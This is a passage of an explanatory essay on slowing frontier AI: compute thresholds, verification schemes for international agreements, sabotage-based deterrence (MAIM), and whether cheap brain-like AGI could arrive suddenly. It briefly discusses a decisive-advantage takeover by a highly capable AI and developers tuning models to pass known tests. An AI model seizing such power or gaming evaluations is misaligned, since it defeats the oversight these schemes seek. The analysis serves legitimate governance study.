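These thresholds share only their unit of measurement with MIRI's. A company that crosses one must do more paperwork and testing, but it may still train the model. The European threshold is ten times MIRI's absolute limit, and the Californian threshold is a hundred times that limit. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the Californian threshold.

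The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of these with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It helps that the group includes Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, as well as the developers that use them. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when a competitor gains ground, which is when the commitment would matter most.

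### Calls for a slowdown from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its message. The letter did not demand a halt. Its request was closer to MIRI's second-best proposal, an off switch, because it would give governments the means to slow AI down without committing them to do so.

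In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Under this law, the government could block a risky training run, and a company with a much stronger new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

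Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan differs from MIRI's in purpose as well as detail. MIRI's team wants to stop before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, because it thinks nobody knows how to control what would follow. Amodei's plan is based on the assumption that companies will build such systems and can learn enough about each one during a waiting period of two or three months to continue safely. Their main similarity is that both would let a government block a training run. Amodei's law could come to resemble a halt if a government used this power often, but would mostly add delays and inspections if it never did.

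David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain, often because those companies helped write them. The charge is plausible for testing and resident evaluators, which cost a rich company relatively little but which a small competitor might not be able to afford. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up. It fits MIRI's agreement even less well, because that agreement would forbid the leading companies' most important work. A company can also profit from a rule that is needed, so Anthropic's interests are a reason to examine the plan's details more than a reason to reject it.

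A stronger objection is that national rules don't bind developers abroad. Yudkowsky raised it against proposals for a national ban on new data centres, pointing out that a superintelligence in another country would be just as deadly. Amodei's waiting period has a similar problem. If the American lead over China is still about six months, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 could use it up, assuming each one delays the next model by its full length and Chinese companies don't wait too. The United States would then have to choose between dropping the rule and persuading China to adopt it, and China's promise would be worth little unless each country could check on the other.

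## 2023–2026: Whether monitoring can work

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI down, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Most proposals for getting that evidence start with chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares chips with the other things an AI developer needs. A state can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a data set. Algorithms are just as easy to copy, and may be the most sensitive information a developer has. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and watch. Electricity is physical too, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI work.

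Counting chips also helps with the hardest part of an inspection, showing that something doesn't exist. If a country has two million AI chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them, at most 100,000 could be doing something forbidden, though that is still enough for a large data centre. This works only if inspectors know the original total, so they would need records from Chinese chip companies such as Huawei as well as from Nvidia and its suppliers. A secret supply would be difficult to set up because few companies can make advanced chips. Harack and colleagues note that the strongest gaming chips are nearly as capable as chips made for AI, so an agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do.

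### Six layers of checks

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, every organisation with a large cluster confidentially declares what it owns and how it uses it. Inspectors must then establish that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else of importance, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. A state could cheat wherever detection is weakest, so if inspectors would catch a forbidden training run at a declared site 99% of the time but would find a secret site only 60% of the time, the scheme is only about 60% reliable.

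Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four points. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Early versions exist, but may not be secure enough | Inspectors may not be able to trust the chips |
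| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Weaker versions see only part of the traffic |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether the declared work explains the chips' total activity | Needs research, but could fit existing sites | Small uses fall within the margin of error |
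| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what a company or state declares | Could start with little preparation | Depends on whether interviewers can recognise a lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence on all four points | Agencies already do this work | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

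Inspectors would learn the most from the first layer, because it is the only one that observes the computation directly. A chip would run only approved system software and sign a record of each job. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit. But inspectors have to trust the chip, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD chips. Makers often can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

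Network taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both countries can examine. A tap records a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and sensors record signals such as power use. A trusted computer then repeats random pieces of the declared training run to see whether it gets roughly the same results. If it does, and the declared work explains nearly all the chips' activity, the chips could have done little undeclared work.

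The amount of computation that could go undetected depends on the size of the site. At a campus like OpenAI's in Abilene, a 5% error in the sensors' estimate would come to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days at 30% of peak speed. That is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train, and 250 times the highest limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. Sensors this accurate could help enforce a limit on the very largest training runs, but enforcing MIRI's limits would require far more precise equipment. Baker and colleagues likewise expect off-chip devices to be most useful early on, while a fairly large error is still tolerable.

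The other three layers rely mainly on the number of people involved. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, not counting the people who built and ran the data centres. In a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly and report violations anonymously. Such programmes would also protect the technical layers, since a state that tampered with the equipment would need help from people who might talk. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

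Harack and colleagues have less confidence in these methods. They think interviews and whistleblowers could help in open settings such as academic research, but couldn't support an agreement that covered armed forces or secret government projects. A state has too many ways to choose, reward and frighten its own employees. This influence also weakens the case for counting six separate layers. Two independent checks that miss 20% and 5% of violations would together miss only 1%. Interviews and whistleblower programmes aren't independent, because a small group that kept quiet in one would probably keep quiet in the other.

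### How long it would take

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They thought engineers might design, build and install off-chip devices in as little as several months of concentrated work. New features inside chips would take several years, because the new chips would also have to replace a large share of the old ones. An agreement to pool resources in a joint project would be much easier to verify, and states could already do so, since the members would see what their own institution was doing.

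These estimates are cautious in some ways, since they assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that inspectors will have to deal with military secrets. The figure of several months still looks optimistic. To keep margins of error small, Baker and colleagues think each AI chip in a data centre might need its own device. That would mean making and fitting millions of devices, at a time when Nvidia was expected to ship up to two million H100s in one year. One device per cabinet would be much quicker to install but less precise.

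All these timelines start only when someone begins the work, and a year after the Oxford report, the work needed to meet its "few years" had hardly begun. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical verification, even by some optimistic measures. Most of the promising methods did not yet have a working prototype.

Some agreements need less of this technology than others. A satellite with an infrared camera can confirm that a data centre has no power, because it gives off no heat. It is much harder to show that a working data centre is doing one kind of research and not another. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict one use of a new model and permit others, so two rival countries would find it harder to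 verify than a complete shutdown. MIRI's agreement falls between the two, because it would stop large training runs but let people keep using existing models.

### Secret sites, declared sites and small experiments

Expensive hardware helps monitors most in finding undeclared sites. Satellite images have helped Epoch AI map many large sites, but Baker and colleagues class such images and inspections of suspicious buildings as supplements, because neither can rule out a site nobody has thought to look at. They put more trust in tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard and inspecting a random sample along the way. Chips sold before the tracking began would be a problem, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

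IFP would give much of this task to intelligence agencies, which could combine informants, intercepted communications, satellite images and sales records. None of these studies gives a probability of success. They seem to imply that a state would struggle to hide a gigawatt campus for long, and that confidence in detection should fall as sites get smaller. If developers can train a large model across many modest data centres, as Harack and colleagues assume, inspectors will have to look for those too.

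Checking what a declared site runs is a separate problem that outside observation doesn't solve. According to Harack and colleagues, even spies and hackers are unlikely to give a government reliable, continuous knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centres. Patterns of power use may distinguish training a model from everyday use of a finished one, but most rules require more detail than that. The inspected country therefore has to cooperate, and the equipment it needs to do so safely is not ready.

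Even a complete record of a training run doesn't show whether the resulting model is dangerous. Somebody also has to choose which technical rule would prevent harm and which tests would detect it. Baker and colleagues treat these choices as a separate, unsolved problem.

Nobody has a good method for noticing research that needs little compute. Baker and colleagues exclude it from their scheme because detecting it would require inspecting small clusters and perhaps home computers, and because random sampling can't easily distinguish a small violation from an ordinary measurement error. The alternative is to watch researchers, as Bostrom expected, but Harack and colleagues consider this probably infeasible. Accounting for everyone who might know a fact is extremely difficult compared with accounting for all the most advanced hardware.

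MIRI's proposed ban on some algorithm research therefore relies on much weaker monitoring than its limits on chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a given AI ability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms both keep improving. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Rules on chip production and expensive experiments could give governments more time to prepare, but would also have drawbacks.

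### Deterrence by sabotage

States might try to stop one another without waiting for an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps with a cyberattack at first and in the extreme case with missiles. Expecting this response should deter states from making such a bid.

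The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped to prevent a nuclear war, but MAIM relies on sabotaging a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating afterward. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this sabotage to American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build their successors. They hope MAIM would last for some years, until states could replace it with something more stable and easier to verify.

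Like a pivotal act, MAIM would stop dangerous projects by force or the threat of it. But several states would have that power, and none would need an AGI to use it. MAIM also depends on AGI being expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is practical because frontier projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily move them underground. If a few people with a personal computer could do the same work, a rival would have no obvious target.

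A target is useful only if the attacker knows when to strike. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons to doubt that states would know:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said that it had surprised them.
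- A breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on frontier AI, so agencies have a great deal to watch.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, particularly since an agent who can report on a project may also be able to steal its secrets.

The result could be an unnecessary attack or a failure to act in time. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud service. Even a fairly good warning sign would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. If one large project in twenty were such a bid, and the sign appeared in 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

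Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that a great power could tell when its rival was about to reach superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposed red lines "unclear and unmonitorable".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, so they would do better to discuss their limits, agree on steps short of war and be more transparent with each other. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down its power grid.

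This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that states could monitor each other well enough to make the threat work. The chosen red line, an intelligence recursion, makes monitoring harder because it is a change in who does the research inside a company. METR needed extensive access to Anthropic to judge how far such a change had gone, and a foreign government would have to learn the same thing by spying or through checks that don't yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get in. But spies who get in may also steal a laboratory's models, and if the laboratory kept them out, rival states would be unsure whether it had crossed the red line.

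Visibility could also increase risk. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew each other's positions often took more risks. MAIM relies on the same knowledge to make states take fewer, which could happen only if they believed their rivals were able and willing to act on what they saw.

### What inspections give away

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks, uses the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban to explain why better instruments may not be enough for an agreement on AI. Early that year, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. They never agreed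 on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Inspectors who check whether a country is complying with an agreement also learn other things about it. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check this, inspectors might examine chip inventories, network traffic and the training work itself. They could then learn how quickly the other country can assemble computing power, where its weak points are and which sites do secret government work. Inspecting a missile silo reveals little beyond the silo itself, because it serves one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets. An AI data centre is as large and visible as a silo field, but like a fermenter it has many uses.

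Daley fears that each attempt to solve the problem will make it worse. A country worried about spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle, because a system that is good at spotting violations is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. Governments have to consider what a rival might infer with future systems from data it collects today.

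The cycle doesn't always prevent agreement. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible in 1987. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that absolute verification did not exist but that the treaty's checks were good enough. The acceptable level of doubt depends on the stakes. Governments joined the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they didn't expect secret violations to threaten them seriously, but they are unlikely to feel that way about superintelligence.

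Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what left the building. Harack and colleagues describe a system that might do this:

1. Equipment at the developer's data centre computes a short code from the data and software used in each job. The code doesn't reveal them, but it would no longer match if somebody changed them.
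2. The developer sends the full material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and now guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the code.
4. They test whether the job obeyed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

One version would use the confidential-computing features of existing AI chips, and another would use new network equipment. The tests remain a difficulty. A developer that knows exactly what they contain can prepare a model to pass them, but tests with undisclosed contents might be a form of espionage, used for instance to find out whether a military AI recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could check the other's tests, but somebody would then have to check those checks, and they leave open whether this can work.

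To find out whether monitoring can work, IFP proposes a consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop the equipment and then coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Teams would first experiment on shared hardware, since a suitable cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. In a competition, they would make mock agreements about how to use small clusters and win prizes for catching one another's violations. The data centre would then be used to test whether the parts worked together on realistic AI jobs at a reasonable cost, and American intelligence agencies would look for weaknesses before any treaty depended on it.

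Technical work on verification can start before diplomats finish negotiating a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing. The checks would also have to be quick, because discovering a forbidden training run gives no useful warning once the developer has copied the finished model.

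A verifiable data centre would help only with declared sites, so IFP still expects intelligence agencies to search for undeclared ones. It also wouldn't give governments a reason to join a monitoring agreement. Daley's agreement assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did expect this, and thought it was ahead, would gain little from letting its rival monitor it.

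## 2023–2026: The case that AGI could still become cheap

Almost every check in a monitoring agreement relies on AGI needing a large number of chips. That requirement could disappear if somebody discovers a new kind of algorithm that needs very little compute, as Byrnes expects, or if researchers keep improving today's methods until a small cluster is enough.

### The brain as an existence proof

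Human brains already do everything that AGI would have to do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes attributes most of human intelligence to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times. He thinks the cortex is a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the argument can be applied to the whole brain. The instructions for building a brain fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

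So at least one fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists, and nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex, but these contradict one another and their simulations do nothing impressive. Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but doesn't take them far beyond what people already know. Children depend less on examples. Those who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

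The brain is evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but not of how much compute it would need on a chip. Byrnes bases his estimate of that on his own views about what the brain computes. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip would be enough, which implies about a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4's training run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 30% of peak speed, ten H100s would take about 39 days to do that much computation, so his figures are roughly consistent. The chips would cost about $300,000.

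Such a run would violate MIRI's proposed agreement, which requires approval above 10^22 FLOP. But 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep without supervision, would finish it in 24 days.

Commenters on the post offered higher estimates. One argued that a brain's strength lies in its many long-distance connections, which graphics chips imitate badly, and that matching it would take about 5,000 modern chips, a figure the commenter got from a chatbot and had not checked. Another put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 15 times the figure above. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, so a small company could afford to develop AGI even at the higher estimate.

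These estimates all assume that somebody has found the algorithm. Evolution found it through an enormous amount of trial and error, and the total would be far higher if researchers had to repeat much of that search. The case for a cheap AGI therefore depends less on the estimates than on whether people can find the algorithm by studying brains and experimenting with small models.

### How the old conclusions follow

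Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, because of how he expects the new AI to learn. It wouldn't imitate people, so it would have to reach human understanding on its own, and most of the obstacles would come before anyone found it impressive. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it much better than any human took little further work. Once a brain-like AI had reached human understanding, its developers could add more artificial neurons, run it faster, or let copies share what they had learned. He thinks reaching superintelligence would then take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

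With tens of thousands of possible developers, governments could not rely on watching large data centres. They would have to control researchers who experiment with small models. Byrnes considers this so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their work as a safer alternative.

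Byrnes sees no way to keep some AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano had hoped that aligned AIs could use up the opportunities for gaining power, such as badly secured chips, before a dangerous AI could exploit them. Byrnes replies that a much more capable AI will find opportunities that the earlier ones couldn't use. He argues that dividing the jump in capability into three or five smaller jumps doesn't help, because at least one of them will still be large enough for the newest AI to overwhelm everything before it. The options he sees left are pivotal acts or an AI that has good motives and acts on its own judgement. Secrecy would help the leading group go more slowly, but he expects it to give them months at best.

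Byrnes accepts that AGI will probably be cheap, sudden and hard to make safe, and that few people will see it coming, but he rejects the boldest of the old conclusions, that careful people should therefore build it first. He says that inventing the new kind of AI would be "part of the problem". He thinks nobody yet knows how to make it safe, so being first would achieve nothing good. He wants researchers to work on making it safe now, while the dangerous technology still looks irrelevant, which is partly why he studies how the brain works. In 2025 he thought the technology was probably 5 to 25 years away.

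### Whether somebody would already have found it

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that overlooked breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These show that people can miss a simple idea for decades, but they are weak evidence about AI, because the AI industry spends billions of dollars on research and the suitcase industry didn't.

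His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is better. A $1 million prize had not produced a proof by the time he wrote, but he points out that a proof can be very hard to find and still look elegant in hindsight. He also mentions the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These cases show that a simple answer can stay hidden from people looking for it, but not that intelligence has one. His evidence for that is the brain.

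Two other objections are that language models might reach superintelligence before any rival approach gets started, or might discover the new approach themselves, as part of a continuous process in which AI improves AI. Byrnes doesn't believe that language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects them only to help researchers find the new approach. He adds that it wouldn't matter much if they did find it, because the danger would still begin with the new approach. This is a fair reply about the danger, but strategy also depends on who makes the discovery. If thousands of AI agents in a large company's data centre made it, that company would probably be the first to use it.

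Some readers also suspected that a new approach would be just another variety of machine learning. Byrnes answers that varieties differ a great deal. In a 2020 comparison, transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model, improved at different rates as compute increased, so past trends may be no guide to an algorithm that works differently from both.

### Whether an expensive version would come first

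In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that somebody will probably have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before anyone has an efficient one, and that large companies already own the data centres to run it. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers might also combine an early version with language models, which would make it useful sooner and the change less abrupt.

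Greenblatt also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to reach a strongly superhuman level as to reach a skilled human's. If 2 × 10^22 FLOP were enough for a human-level AGI, a strongly superhuman one would need 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take two to twenty years to perform that much computation, unless the algorithm also became more efficient.

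Byrnes replied that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would not impress anyone. He thought adding imitation would make it worse, much as a reflex to repeat whatever they heard would make a person learn less. Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. There could be twenty such parts, each difficult to discover. Someone else answered that a person who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

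The steam engine analogy shows how progress could be sudden even if evolution was gradual, but it doesn't rebut the point about scale, because a complete engine can still waste fuel. If the first working AGI is inefficient, it will need a large cluster, and the cheap version will come later. The world would then have some warning before the cheap version arrived. How much would depend on how quickly people improved the algorithm and whether the first developer let them.

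### Testing the predictions about language models

Byrnes predicted that language models would remain ordinary productivity aids, like search engines and programming tools, and would not become autonomous researchers. The comparison with search engines already seems to understate what the models can do, but it is less clear whether they can do research on their own.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most direct test. METR estimated that the company's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments, which produces some of the extra progress. METR warns that much of the evidence has several plausible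 interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses it when AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon cross this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it probably already had.

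However, these estimates don't show that language models could replace a company's researchers, because AI can also speed up research by writing code and running experiments for them.

His other predictions are harder to test. He said that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, but growing a company that large usually takes years, so even a capable model might not have had time. He also predicted that the new kind of AI would start to look impressive no more than two years before superintelligence. If nobody has seen impressive results from it, that is consistent with both his prediction and the view that no such algorithm is close.

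### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress could make AGI cheap even without a new kind of AI. If researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, a small company will eventually be able to afford to train a system that only a large one can train today. How soon depends on the rate of progress, which is uncertain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The researchers then assumed that:

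ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of:

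e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

The plausible range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from k. Two of the three Llama generations imply a factor of 4 or 5 a year and the third implies 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why they differ.

A simpler method, which tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a fixed level of performance, gives higher figures. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it gave a median reduction of 16 times a year and a weighted average of nearly 60. Critics thought these figures too high, because developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks and because models that reason at length need less training compute partly by using more for each answer. But one critic agreed that the older estimate of 3 times a year was too low for developers who are catching up.

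Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. Followers know the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The higher rates are therefore more relevant to a small group copying an existing ability than to a company trying to reach a new one.

A hundredfold reduction takes ln(100) ÷ ln(annual rate) years. The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Its last column shows how many years it would take for the same ability to need only 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in 100 days at 30% of peak speed.

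| Annual reduction in compute | Years until it needs 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Most people would call any of these periods short. But the table assumes that the rate stays constant while the compute shrinks by a factor of more than a thousand, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

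### A sceptic about efficiency who expects cheap AGI

Byrnes himself raises some of the doubts. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training by less than ten times since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining reduction to better data and to engineering that makes fuller use of particular chips. Such engineering has a limit, because a chip can't be used beyond 100% of its capacity.

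As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a small model called nanochat that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes thinks it could consist of:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual factors are guesses, and other combinations would also give 600. But if they are about right, only a small part of the saving came from algorithms that would help any kind of AI.

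Byrnes expects AGI to become this cheap even though he thinks progress in efficiency has been slow, and he uses the slow progress to support his view of takeoff. If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find an approach, there will be little left to improve once they find the right one, and superintelligence could follow quickly. If efficiency instead comes from a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years, a new approach would probably also start out inefficient and improve gradually, as Greenblatt expects.

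Evidence that language models keep getting much cheaper strengthens one argument for a cheap AGI, that small groups will be able to copy these models, but weakens the other, that a new algorithm will bring a sudden jump. Byrnes calls the history of language models weak evidence either way, and thinks a brain-like AI would depend much less on data and compute.

### The size of Claude's training runs

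In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said rapid algorithmic progress was why most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN quotes the disclosure as saying that in many cases the models used considerably less. The 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

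An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days at 30% of peak speed therefore needs:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.30 × 100 × 86,400) = about 39,000 H100s

In the faster 8-bit arithmetic used to describe OpenAI's Abilene campus, the number falls to about 19,000, or roughly 2% of the campus.

Such a run is still far beyond the means of a basement project. Buying 39,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost almost $1.2 billion, but a developer can rent them. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $67 million. That is less than the $100 million that, in 2008, Yudkowsky thought a local project might raise. If the compute required falls to 10^24 FLOP, the run would cost about $670,000 at the same price.

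These are the costs of repeating a run when the developer already knows exactly what to do. The models may also not be the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that matching it with the improvements made since then would still take about 10^26.

### What a small project would still lack

A company runs many experiments before it trains a finished model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that limiting this share to 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, even though the rule wouldn't limit the size of any single run.

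Tadepalli uses a simple model, which he takes from Greenblatt, to show how people and experiments depend on each other:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A small group with as much research labour as a leading company but 1% of its compute would progress at about an eighth of the company's speed. It would need about 43 times as much labour to match it. AI agents could supply some of that labour, but running them also takes compute. The exponents are only one way to describe the relationship, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that neither input can easily replace the other.

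Some experiments are small, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in less than a day. The small scale of this work is a problem for any agreement that tries to slow algorithmic progress only by limiting chips, since MIRI's proposed limit is 16 H100s.

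These figures understate the compute researchers used, because published papers rarely count failed experiments or later tests on larger models. The compute used for this research was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, developing a typical improvement in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s. Some of the growth may have occurred simply because researchers had more chips, and Barnett expects them to find ways to experiment with less compute if chips become scarce.

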